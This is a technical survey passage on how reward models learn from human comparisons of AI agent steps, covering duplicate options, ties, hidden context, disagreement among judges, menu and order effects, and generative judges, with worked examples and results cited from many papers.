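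Two reward models each learned from 800 queries. The first model's data had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer per query, while the second's had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The simulated judges had the same tastes in both cases. On new pairs, the first model matched the judges' choices about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The second matched them less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

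The reversal follows from Luce's rule. Call the short answer A and the informative ones B, and suppose 70% of people want B and don't care which copy they get. When people choose among one A and three Bs, A gets 30% of the choices and each B gets 23.3%. To match these shares, the fitted model has to score A higher than each B by ln(30/23.3) = 0.25. If people instead chose between one A and one B, the model would score B higher by ln(70/30) = 0.85.

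In general, if a share p of people prefer B and the menu has k copies of it, each copy gets p/k of the choices and A gets 1 − p. The fitted difference is

s_B − s_A = ln(p/k) − ln(1 − p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln k

The copies therefore lower B's score by exactly ln k. B scores higher only if p/k > 1 − p, or equivalently p > k/(k + 1). That requires more than half of people for one copy, more than 75% for three, and more than 90% for nine.

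Real menus vary, so Xu and colleagues also consider n proposals drawn at random from a language model. Let q be the probability that a proposal is of the kind most people prefer. With enough data, training ends up favouring the other kind if the share of people in the majority is less than

F = (q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ)

F is the average share of the majority's preferred kind on menus that contain both kinds. For pairs, F is always one half, so the majority wins. For menus of four, F is 66% when q is 80%, and it approaches 75% as q approaches 1. A better agent therefore makes the problem worse, because it raises F by filling the menu with variations on the step that people want.

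Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice from a long menu into several pairwise choices might be more robust. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen option as beating each option the person passed over, doesn't help here. If 100 people choose from a menu of A and three Bs, the 30 who choose A give it 90 wins over B, while the 70 who choose a B give B only 70 wins over A. The fitted difference is ln(90/70) = 0.25 in favour of A, the same as before. Asking people to rank all four options helps, because each of the 70 places all three Bs above A, which gives B 210 wins to A's 90.

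Copies can also affect training on pairs when the agent's own probability for a message is used as its score, as in inclusive learning. Suppose 60% of people prefer asking, which the agent can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer deleting, which it can phrase in 100 ways. Training then makes each question 1.5 times as likely as each deletion command, so the questions together have a probability of only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%. Xu and colleagues prove that the preferred kind of message disappears as the number of alternatives grows.

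### What pairwise votes can and cannot hide

Votes on pairs alone cannot contradict IIA. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) notes that the classical tests of Luce's rule use his choice axiom when every menu is available and his product rule when people choose only between pairs. The product rule is another form of additivity. Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is "not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs in the usual way.

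Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that duplicates can change the scores learned from pairwise votes. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of an option hardly changes any existing score and gives the copy nearly the same score as the original. The standard Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on extreme scores is not robust in this sense, even with unlimited votes on every pair.

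This happens because the fit ranks options by average win rate, so a copy of an option counts as another opponent. Suppose 60% of people rank asking first and 40% rank it last, and in both groups 75% prefer listing to deleting. The table shows the average win rates with one deletion command and with two, counting each option as winning half of its comparisons with itself, as Procaccia and colleagues do.

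| Step | One deletion command | Two, with full weight | Two, with half weight each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 56.7% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| List | 55.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Delete (each command) | 38.3% | 41.3% | 38.3% |

The second command moves listing into first place, because listing does better against deletion than asking does. Unlike the counterexample in the paper, this one contains no cycle.

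These findings don't conflict. Xu and colleagues considered two kinds of option, in which case copies never change which kind ranks first in a fit to evenly sampled pairs. Copies can change the order only if there are at least three kinds and the log-odds are not additive. If people's preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a fit without a penalty would give the same scores however many copies the data contained.

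### Weighting options by how much space they cover

The last column of the table shows the idea behind the repair that Procaccia and colleagues propose. They represent each option as a point in a space of possible options. An option's weight w is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other option in the data. The weighted fit minimizes

−Σ w_i w_j p_ij log σ(s_i − s_j) + (λ/2) Σ w_i s_i²

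where p_ij is the share of people who prefer i to j, the first sum runs over every ordered pair, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fit ranks options by their average win rate with each opponent counted according to its weight.

In one of the paper's examples, options at three corners of a square space have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth option very close to the third corner gives the two neighbours weights of 0.395 and 0.025, and lowers the other two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that similar options have similar value to each person.

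In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, then judged pairs of them while playing three types of reader. The largest group, 40% of readers, liked romance best, then art, then food. The other two groups were 30% each. One liked food best, then romance, then art, and the other liked art best, then food, then romance. A second dataset added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which were nearly the same as the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

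With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the average rewards hardly changed between the two datasets. This shows that the weighted fit can work with a neural network and only one vote per pair. As Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge, the result provides little evidence about how often clones cause trouble, because they chose the topics and the readers' tastes to produce the effect.

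The weights depend on how the developer measures distance. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method replaces the problem of detecting duplicates with that of specifying when two options count as close. The method also gives a large weight to any option that is far from the rest. If one proposal is to reformat the disk, it may get much of the total weight, and every other step's score will then depend heavily on how that step compares with reformatting. A developer should remove such steps before calculating weights.

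Giving up scores doesn't entirely solve the problem either. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies don't affect the mixed policy that Nash learning is meant to find, but a near-copy can, no matter how close it is to the original.

### Ties and forced choices

People who compare two equivalent commands may want to answer that neither is better. Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model in two main ways to allow this answer. In the model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. If π_i and π_j are the strengths and θ is at least 1,

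P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + θπ_j)

and ties take up whatever probability remains after i's wins and j's wins. The threshold on the score scale is ln θ. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 treats a tie as a third option whose strength is proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

A larger ν means more ties. With θ = 2 in one model and ν = 1 in the other, two equally strong options tie a third of the time. The models' predictions differ when one option is stronger. The table uses a strength of 4 for asking and 1 for deleting, so the true difference in scores is 1.39. The last two columns show the difference that a plain Bradley–Terry fit would find if the developer discarded the ties or counted each one as half a win for each option.

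| Model behind the votes | Ask wins | Tie | Delete wins | Ties discarded | Ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 67% | 22% | 11% | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 1.39 | 0.92 |

Discarding ties is harmless if Davidson's model is right, but it exaggerates the estimated difference between two options if Rao and Kupper's is right. Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the difference in both cases. Neither method changes the order of the two options, but the choice affects any use that depends on the size of the difference. A developer who has recorded ties can fit both models and see which predicts held-out votes better.

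Both models assume that ties depend only on how close the scores are, which is a poor assumption when some options are clones. Two deletion commands have equal scores, and nearly everyone calls them a tie. Asking and listing could also have equal scores because half the judges strongly prefer each one, but then few judges would call them a tie. A single θ or ν cannot fit both pairs. The share of ties therefore provides information about clones that the scores don't, so ties are worth recording even if the final model ignores them.

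If judges have to choose, the effect on the scores depends on how they break the tie. Choosing at random wastes the votes but doesn't distort the scores, because the two commands come out equal. Random choices also limit the accuracy that any reward model can reach, since it can predict only half of them.

Consistent tie-breaking is more harmful. In the earlier example, 95% of people preferred the deletion command that prints a list, although the list hardly mattered to them. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted model predicts that about two thirds of people prefer asking over that command, when 79% do. Forcing judges to choose between two ways of deleting made one of them look much closer in popularity to asking than it is. Letting judges call the two commands a tie would have removed most of this distortion.

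### Finding duplicates and reweighting them

Similar wording is a bad guide to whether two agent steps are nearly identical. One stray space can make a command delete everything instead of one folder, while a shell command and a Python script with no words in common can have the same effect. It is safer to compare effects. A developer can restore a saved copy of the computer before running each proposed step, then compare the resulting files, messages and permissions. The comparison should include whether the user can undo the step, since moving a folder to the recycle bin and erasing it may look the same in a list of remaining files.

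Votes provide a second check. If two steps are clones, most judges should call them a tie, and both should have about the same win rate against every other step. Matching win rates are hard to confirm with few votes. With 100 votes per pair, a developer can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

A direct test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) uses a longer menu. Suppose 80% of people choose asking over one deletion command. Luce's rule predicts that 57% will choose asking when the menu has three deletion commands. If people treat the three commands as one option, the figure will stay at 80%. About 90 votes on each menu are enough to distinguish these predictions. A developer who collects only pairs and always picks the highest-scoring step can skip this test, but one who collects choices from longer menus needs it.

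Once the developer has grouped the duplicates, the simplest fix for exact copies is to merge them and pool their votes. For choices from longer menus, the developer records which group the person chose and lists each group once. In the Oppenheimer example, the data then contain 70 choices for B and 30 for A, and the difference returns to 0.85 in favour of B. If near-copies are worth keeping separate, the developer can weight each option by one divided by the size of its group, and each comparison by the product of its two options' weights. Comparisons within a group then matter little, so the developer can use a separate rule to choose among the group's members, such as always using the command that prints what it removed.

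The same grouping matters when the agent acts. An agent that picks commands at random with probabilities proportional to exp(score) will delete too often if it has many ways of deleting, even if every score is right. It can avoid this by first choosing a group, then choosing a command within that group.

A developer can also test how much duplicates matter without collecting new votes. For a few saved histories with votes on every pair, the developer adds an artificial copy of one step and refits the model. The copy gets the same results as the original against every other step, and a tie with the original. If the same step ranks first whichever step the developer copies, duplicates are unlikely to change what the agent does in those histories. If one or two copies change which step ranks first, the developer should group the proposals before training on the rest of the data.

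## Finding what the score leaves out: situations, judges and the way options are shown

Even after a developer merges duplicates and balances the schedule, the score can be misleading, because people's choices may depend on something missing from the training data. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context. It can involve the situation (e.g. whether the user has a backup), the judge (e.g. a dislike of interruptions) or the presentation (e.g. which step appeared first).

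### When judges know more than the data record

Suppose deleting the old folder is worth +1 to the user in 90% of cases, because it saves time, and −50 in the other 10%, because the folder holds the only copy of something important. Asking is worth 0 either way. The judges know which case applies, but the recorded history is the same in both. Deleting therefore wins 90% of the comparisons, and its fitted score is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 higher than the score for asking, even though its mean value is lower, at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1.

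The votes don't depend on how much harm deleting does in the harmful cases. If its value there were −2 instead of −50, its mean value would be +0.7, but every vote would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always rank options by mean value from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has. Noisy choices help only a little. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model within each case, 73% choose deleting in the harmless cases and almost nobody does in the harmful ones. Overall, 66% choose deleting, so its score is still 0.65 higher.

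Their main theorem is that, if every pair gets the same number of votes, the fit still ranks options by average win rate, or Borda count, but the average now covers hidden contexts as well as opponents. They also show that the Borda count can be written as

Borda count of A = average over contexts z of F_z(u(A, z))

where u(A, z) is the value of option A in context z, and F_z(x) is the share of options worth less than x in that context. So only an option's rank in each context counts.

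One of their simulations shows how much this can matter. Options are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the hidden context is a coin toss. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number. Options above 0.8 are worth double their number after heads and nothing after tails, which also averages to their own number. By the formula, the option 0.9 ranks above 90% of the options after heads and 10% after tails (counting ties as half), an average of 50%. The option 0.4 also averages 50%. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore treats the two as equal, although 0.9 is worth more than twice as much on average. In the simulation, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

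Hidden context is usually harmless if it affects every option in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks options by mean value if the hidden variation is independent across options, has the same distribution for each, and meets a mild condition on its shape. The random fluctuations in Thurstone's Case V meet all three conditions. Deleting and asking fail the same-distribution condition, because the value of deleting depends heavily on the situation and the value of asking hardly does.

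### Recording the situation

A developer can look for missing facts by asking judges to explain a sample of their choices, then noting anything they mention that is not in the history. If adding one of these facts as an input improves predictions of held-out votes, that fact was probably part of the hidden context.

In the example, the network could then learn that people prefer deleting when there is a backup and asking when there isn't. An agent that followed this rule would earn 0.9 on average. This works only if the agent can check for a backup before it acts. If it can't, the judges should see only what the agent sees. A judge who knows that one such folder in ten is irreplaceable, but not which one, must weigh the risk and has good reason to choose asking.

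In the forked runs described earlier, judges see how each step turned out. A judge who sees that a deletion did no harm knows something the agent couldn't have known when it acted. Showing the judge ten endings for each step, including the one where the user loses the folder, gives a fairer picture of the decision.

Another way to learn about stakes is to ask for ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting scores to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the mean value even when the context is hidden. Raters' standards drift, but a rough rating of how bad the worst outcome would be may still distinguish −2 from −50.

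### Learning a distribution instead of a score

When nobody knows what the missing fact is, a model can at least estimate how much an option's value varies. In distributional preference learning, the network outputs a range of possible values for each option. One version gives option A a normal distribution with mean μ_A and spread σ_A, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

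This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated fluctuations and a separate spread for each option. Another version, which the researchers call categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. Both also provide a measure of hidden context for a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

A low r² suggests that much of the variation in value comes from something outside the data.

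Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of chatbot responses. Judges had chosen the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The combined data did not record which criterion they had used. In the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method detected the mixture, since r² was lowest for the combined data in both versions. But r² differs so much between versions that developers should only compare values from the same version.

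The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and how often its rankings matched people's judgments of which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The cautious versions score each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean.

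| Model | Training data | Preferred harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

All of the improvement came from caution. Without it, both distributional models scored harmful responses above harmless ones more often than the standard model did. The researchers say it would be better to train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them explicitly, but this requires knowing which question each judge answered.

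The method has further limits when applied to agent steps. In the disk-space example, the 90% vote fits a model in which deleting has a mean of 1.28 and a spread of 1, and asking is fixed at 0. The 1st percentile for deleting is then −1.05, which is below 0, so a cautious agent asks. But the vote fits equally well if deleting is fixed at 1.28 and asking has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and then a cautious agent deletes. Only comparisons with other steps can show which of the two varies. Even with those comparisons, a loss of 2 and a loss of 50 fit equally well if both rank last.

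The method also treats the values of the two options as independent, although the same situation affects both. For example, two deletion commands may both be excellent with a backup and terrible without one. The model then has to give each command a wide spread of values, so it will underestimate how consistently people prefer the slightly better one.

### Disagreement between judges and within them

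A 50–50 vote between asking and deleting can arise in at least three ways. Every judge may be torn, half may firmly prefer asking and half deleting, or nobody may care but all have to choose anyway. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. The developer can average the votes if judges are torn and record a tie if nobody cares, but the agent may need to adapt to its user if judges firmly disagree.

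Showing the same judge the same pair twice separates lasting disagreement from indecision. Let m be a judge's leaning, from −1 for someone who always picks the second option to +1 for someone who always picks the first, and let τ be the variance of m across judges. Then

(rate at which two judges disagree) − (rate at which one judge disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

Suppose two randomly chosen judges disagree half the time, but a judge who sees the same pair again changes their answer only 20% of the time. Then τ is 0.6, which would fit a population where half the judges choose asking 89% of the time and the other half choose it 11% of the time. This check needs few judges, since 100 judges answering twice would give the 20% a standard error of 4 percentage points. Offering a "no preference" option measures the third case directly.

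The formula assumes that a judge's two answers are independent apart from their lasting preference. Judges who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes disagreement look more lasting than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated votes, where this cannot happen. Spacing out the repeats and mixing in other pairs should help.

### What choices among three add

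Repeated votes show that judges differ on one pair, but a developer also needs to know which preferences go together. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one pairwise vote per person may not reveal which do, even with an unlimited number of people. Their proof uses two equal-sized groups with opposite scores. If one group prefers A to B with probability σ(x), the other does with probability σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so the overall rate is 50% for every pair, whatever their scores are.

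Suppose half the judges are cautious and give asking a score of 2, listing the largest files 0 and deleting −2, while the other half are hasty and give the reverse. Each pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as if nobody had a preference. A choice among all three steps reveals the disagreement, because judges pick listing much less often than asking or deleting.

| Choice | Everyone is indifferent | Two opposed groups |
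|---|---|---|
| Either option in any pair | 50% | 50% |
| Asking, out of three | 33% | 44% |
| Listing, out of three | 33% | 12% |
| Deleting, out of three | 33% | 44% |

Few people in either group put listing first, so it does much worse on the longer menu than in pairs. A full ranking of the three steps would provide even more information, because it also links each person's first choice to their last.

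A single menu of three isn't enough, since a united population that dislikes listing could produce the same three-way shares. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an econometric theorem that applies when each person's scores are a weighted sum of known features. Choices among three or more options then determine the distribution of weights, provided that the features vary enough, what people see is unrelated to what they want, and extreme weights are rare enough. Sher, Fox and colleagues found in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices* that without known features, choices from varying menus only partly determine how preferences are distributed.

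Pairwise comparisons can sometimes reveal separate groups of voters. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if there are exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, the preference rates for five or more options almost always determine both sets of scores. Five options give ten pairwise rates and nine unknowns: four score differences for each group and the groups' relative size. Three options give only three rates for five unknowns. Two equal groups with opposite scores are one of the rare exceptions. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, and a population close to an exception would need a great many.

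Chidambaram and colleagues also tested how much it helps to offer three options instead of two. They simulated people with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one answer from each person. Their method alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and training a language model for each group. With two options, the best models for the two opposed personalities were 51.5% and 55.0% accurate at predicting preferences. With three, both figures rose to 58.4%, but accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true groups known reached 71% to 77%, so the third option closed only a small part of the gap.

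It is often easier to collect many comparisons from each judge and record who made them. Researchers can then estimate each judge's preferences, although they need more distinct pairs when there are more features. Even two votes per person are useful. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use pairs of votes from the same person to partly correct the training of a single model for a mixed population.

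### Deciding between groups

Once a developer has separate scores for cautious and hasty judges, an agent can use the set that matches its user's preference, if that preference is known. Otherwise someone has to decide how to combine the scores, and fitting a standard model to the pooled votes amounts to choosing Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours compromises over options that divide people. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of readers scoring summaries. One group scores long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0, and another gives the reverse. The third scores medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them first.

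They found a similar result in a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Of the four possible answers, Borda count ranked first an answer that was only the second or third choice of each political group. A different answer had the highest average of the groups' estimated scores. The researchers selected this question and inferred the scores from a model, so the result shows that the two rules can disagree on real opinions but not how often they do.

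Shirali and colleagues argue for using the average score. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' scores for each option gives the same ranking for every set of scores consistent with the votes. Maximizing the worst-off group's score can give different rankings, because adding 5 to all of one group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing any prediction. But an average gives more weight to groups that vote more consistently, because their scores are further apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving weight to strong feelings can be dangerous if a small group has extreme preferences.

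Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that group. The arbitrary constants cancel out of this difference. On votes simulated from opinion polls in four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training.

Judges who know how their votes will be used may also vote strategically. A judge who wants asking to rank first and sees listing as its main rival could vote for deleting over listing just to lower listing's win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to create this incentive.

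### Differences that judges miss

People can also want the same thing but fail to notice which option provides it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes the votes on a pair as

log-odds of i over j = η_ij + β_ij (R_i − R_j)

R is the reward that people would assign after considering everything relevant. The attention β_ij measures how much of the difference between the options affects the choice, and η_ij is a default tendency to choose i, such as a habit of picking the first option. A vote near 50–50 can mean that the options are about equally good or that the important difference is hard to see.

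Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. Suppose 55% of judges prefer one clean-up script to another, which is a log-odds of 0.2. All three of these explanations fit:

| Difference in reward | Attention | Default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the script that most people chose is much worse than the other one, perhaps because it also deletes a hidden configuration file. Collecting more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2.

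If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, it only changes the scale of the scores, but uneven attention can change their order. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best option, B is second and C is last, and most people choose correctly in every pair. The difference between B and C is easy to see, so 88% choose B over C, while only 60% choose A over B or A over C. B's average win rate is then 64% and A's is 60%, and the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

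Low attention also makes votes less informative. When attention falls to a tenth, the developer needs about 100 times as many votes to learn which of two similar options is better, even if the developer knows the level of attention and there are no defaults.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part of the log-odds made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley–Terry model was true. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half-wins. Combining different prompts and judges could also have caused the difference. The effect on predictions was tiny, since the best set of scores lost only about 0.003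 bits per comparison, and part of that loss was sampling noise.

Data on how people reach their choices can help to separate the explanations. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but the response time gave some. Attention also varied a lot between people, and the effect of the same difference on their choices varied by a factor of six. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at a bar they are already inclined to choose.

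Judging agent steps is much more complicated than judging angles, so response times alone are unlikely to show whether judges missed something. A more direct test is to give some randomly chosen judges more time and a plain list of the files each script changes, or to let them use the finished product. If the vote for a script is 55% among the other judges but 20% among these, the other judges missed something. The developer then needs new votes from better-informed judges, because adding the file list to the model's inputs cannot correct votes from people who never read it.

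### How other options on the menu change a choice

How options are presented can influence people's choices even when they know everything relevant. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) described the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose judges are choosing between asking and deleting. Adding a vaguely worded question as a third option could make a clear question look better, because the clear question beats the vague one in every respect, whereas deleting is at least faster than both. According to *Notes on (Huber et al. 1982)*, a reader's summary of the paper, the better option's share rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points. If asking and deleting were level at first and nobody chose the vague question, an increase of that size would take asking from 50% to 59.2%. Adding the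 vague question would therefore give asking a lead of 0.37 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

In 1989, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which people tend to favour an option more when it lies between two extremes. In a later experiment, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When the options also included a $470 camera, 57% chose the middle one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The odds of choosing the $240 camera over the $170 one rose from 1 to 2.6. Similarly, a rule to delete files that nobody has opened for 12 months may look more reasonable when it appears between a 6-month rule and an 18-month rule.

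Both effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as near-duplicates do, but they also violate a weaker rule called regularity. Regularity means that adding an option cannot increase the share of people who choose one of the others. A population satisfies this rule if each member has a fixed ranking, because someone who picks an option from a long menu would also pick it from a shorter menu that includes it. Hidden differences between judges can therefore explain why duplicates split votes, but not why adding a decoy increases another option's share.

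Researchers disagree about how much these effects matter outside the laboratory. Critics found that the attraction effect usually appears when experimenters describe products with numbers, such as a durability of 7.2, but usually disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. Defenders reply that people have to notice that one option is worse than another before it can act as a decoy. Whether the effect appears when people compare agent steps may depend on how the steps are shown. A menu that lists gigabytes freed and risk scores resembles the experiments where the effect is strongest, while a screen recording of each run is more like the photographs.

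When judges see only two options, no third option can act as a decoy, although they may remember one from an earlier comparison. If judges choose from longer menus, the developer should vary the other options at random and record the whole menu. A model can then estimate how the menu changes people's choices, but it cannot determine whether the even split or the 2.6-to-1 preference reflects what people really want. The most defensible menu resembles the choice the agent will face.

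### Order effects as home advantage

The order of two options is easier to correct for. Sports statisticians face the same problem because teams tend to do better at home, and they add a constant h to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of home team i beating visitor j = s_i − s_j + h

For agent steps, the "home" option is the one that appears first or on the left. Suppose 86% of judges choose asking over deleting when asking appears first, and 73% do when it appears second. The log-odds are about 1.8 and 1.0. Their average, 1.4, is the difference in scores between asking and deleting, and half the gap between them, 0.4, is h, the advantage of appearing first. The developer leaves h out when the agent uses the scores.

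This works only if order is not tied to the options themselves. If the software always puts the agent's favourite step first, the model cannot separate people's liking for the step from the effect of its position. Choosing the order at random solves the problem. If each option appears first half the time, even a model without h gives a difference of about 1.34 when the true difference is 1.39 and h is 0.4. To have an 80% chance of confirming an effect as large as the one above, a developer needs about 150 votes in each order, if different people vote each time.

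A preference for a certain style is harder to detect. If judges favour steps with longer explanations, the default has the form b_i − b_j, where b is the bonus an option gets for its style. Xing points out that a Bradley–Terry model can fit such votes perfectly by adding each option's bonus to its score, so tests for cycles and additivity won't detect this preference. To measure b, a developer can write a short and a long explanation for the same step and assign them to judges at random. The developer can then add length as an input to the model and hold it constant when scoring steps.

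### Telling the causes apart

One small experiment on a few saved histories can test for all of these problems. Each judge sees every pair twice, with a gap in between and the order reversed the second time, and can answer "no preference". Randomly chosen judges also get extra information or a longer list of options.

| Result | Likely cause | Does recording more inputs solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes change when judges learn a fact missing from the history | Hidden situation | Yes, if the agent can learn the fact before acting |
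| Judges repeat their own answers but disagree with each other | Different preferences | Partly. It separates the groups, but someone must decide between them |
| Votes change when judges get more time or a summary of information they already had | Limited attention | No. The developer needs new votes from better-informed judges |
| Votes change when the options swap places | Order effect | Yes, if order varies independently of the options |
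| Votes change when the menu gets longer | Attraction, compromise or near-duplicates | Partly. Someone must decide which menu to use |

The causes can overlap. A judge who changes their answer may have been guessing, or may have pictured a folder with a backup the first time and no backup the second time. A quick way to find out is to ask such judges what they had assumed, and their answers may reveal which fact to record.

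## What generative and rubric-based reward models change

Generative reward models, which write out their judgments, and rubric-based ones, which check written criteria, can drop some of the Bradley–Terry assumptions. They may still be affected by cycles, schedule effects or hidden context in people's votes, because developers train many of them on the same pairwise votes. An assumption can also return when developers convert the verdict of the language model, often called a judge, into a reward.

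### Judging one step, a pair or a list

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sorts generative reward models by how many options they read at once. A pointwise judge reads the history and one step, then writes a critique and a score. If the step deletes the old folder, the judge might note that the agent never looked for a backup and give it 3 out of 10. A pairwise judge reads two steps and names the better one. A listwise judge reads all the options and ranks or scores them.

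| Format | What the judge reads with the history | Calls for 3 steps | Calls for 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One step | 3 | 8 |
| Pairwise | Two steps | 3 | 28 |
| Listwise | Every step | 1 | 1 |

Comparing every pair of n steps takes n(n − 1)/2 calls. Asking about each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first position, doubles that.

A pointwise judge puts every step on a single scale and satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because it scores each step without seeing the other options. But its scores can vary between runs, which makes cycles possible again. Suppose it scores asking 2, 4 or 9, listing 1, 6 or 8, and deleting 3, 5 or 7, each equally often. If the developer uses one run per step, asking beats listing in five of the nine combinations, listing beats deleting in five, and deleting beats asking in five. Averaging many runs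 removes the cycle, since all three steps then score 5.

A pairwise judge needs no scale and can represent any pattern of preferences. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that pairwise verdicts tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to people's judgments. But reinforcement learning needs a number for each step, and an obvious choice is the share of comparisons that the step wins. In the earlier example, 55% of people prefer asking to either alternative, and 95% prefer listing to deleting. With this score, even a pairwise judge that reproduced these rates perfectly would put listing first, as the Bradley–Terry fit does.

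Shortcuts that save calls have a similar problem. Song and colleagues describe one system that runs a knockout tournament and another that compares every candidate with a single reference. If people prefer deleting to asking, asking to listing, and listing to deleting, the step that skips the first round wins the knockout. In the other system, the ranking depends on which step the developer picked as the reference.

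Listwise judges don't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). This helps if the judge treats three deletion commands as one option. But Song and colleagues point out that a step's score can shift when the other candidates change. Asking the user a question might score 9 next to a reckless deletion and 6 next to a better-worded question, so a developer can't safely compare scores from different sets of candidates.

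### Reinforcement on human choices

Developers can prompt an existing language model to act as a judge, or train it on people's votes. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual rewards for this training. A pairwise judge gets a reward of 1 if it names the option people chose and 0 otherwise. A pointwise judge scores each option separately and gets a reward of 1 if the chosen option has the higher score.

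The judge writes several assessments of the same pair, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Suppose a person preferred the response that asked over the one that deleted, and three of the judge's four assessments agree with that choice. Those three each get a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.58 for each correct assessment and −1.73 for the wrong one. These values determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each assessment.

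This objective contains no logistic curve, which changes what the judge learns from a split vote. If 67% of people prefer asking to listing and the judge names asking a share q of the time, its expected reward is

0.67q + 0.33(1 − q)

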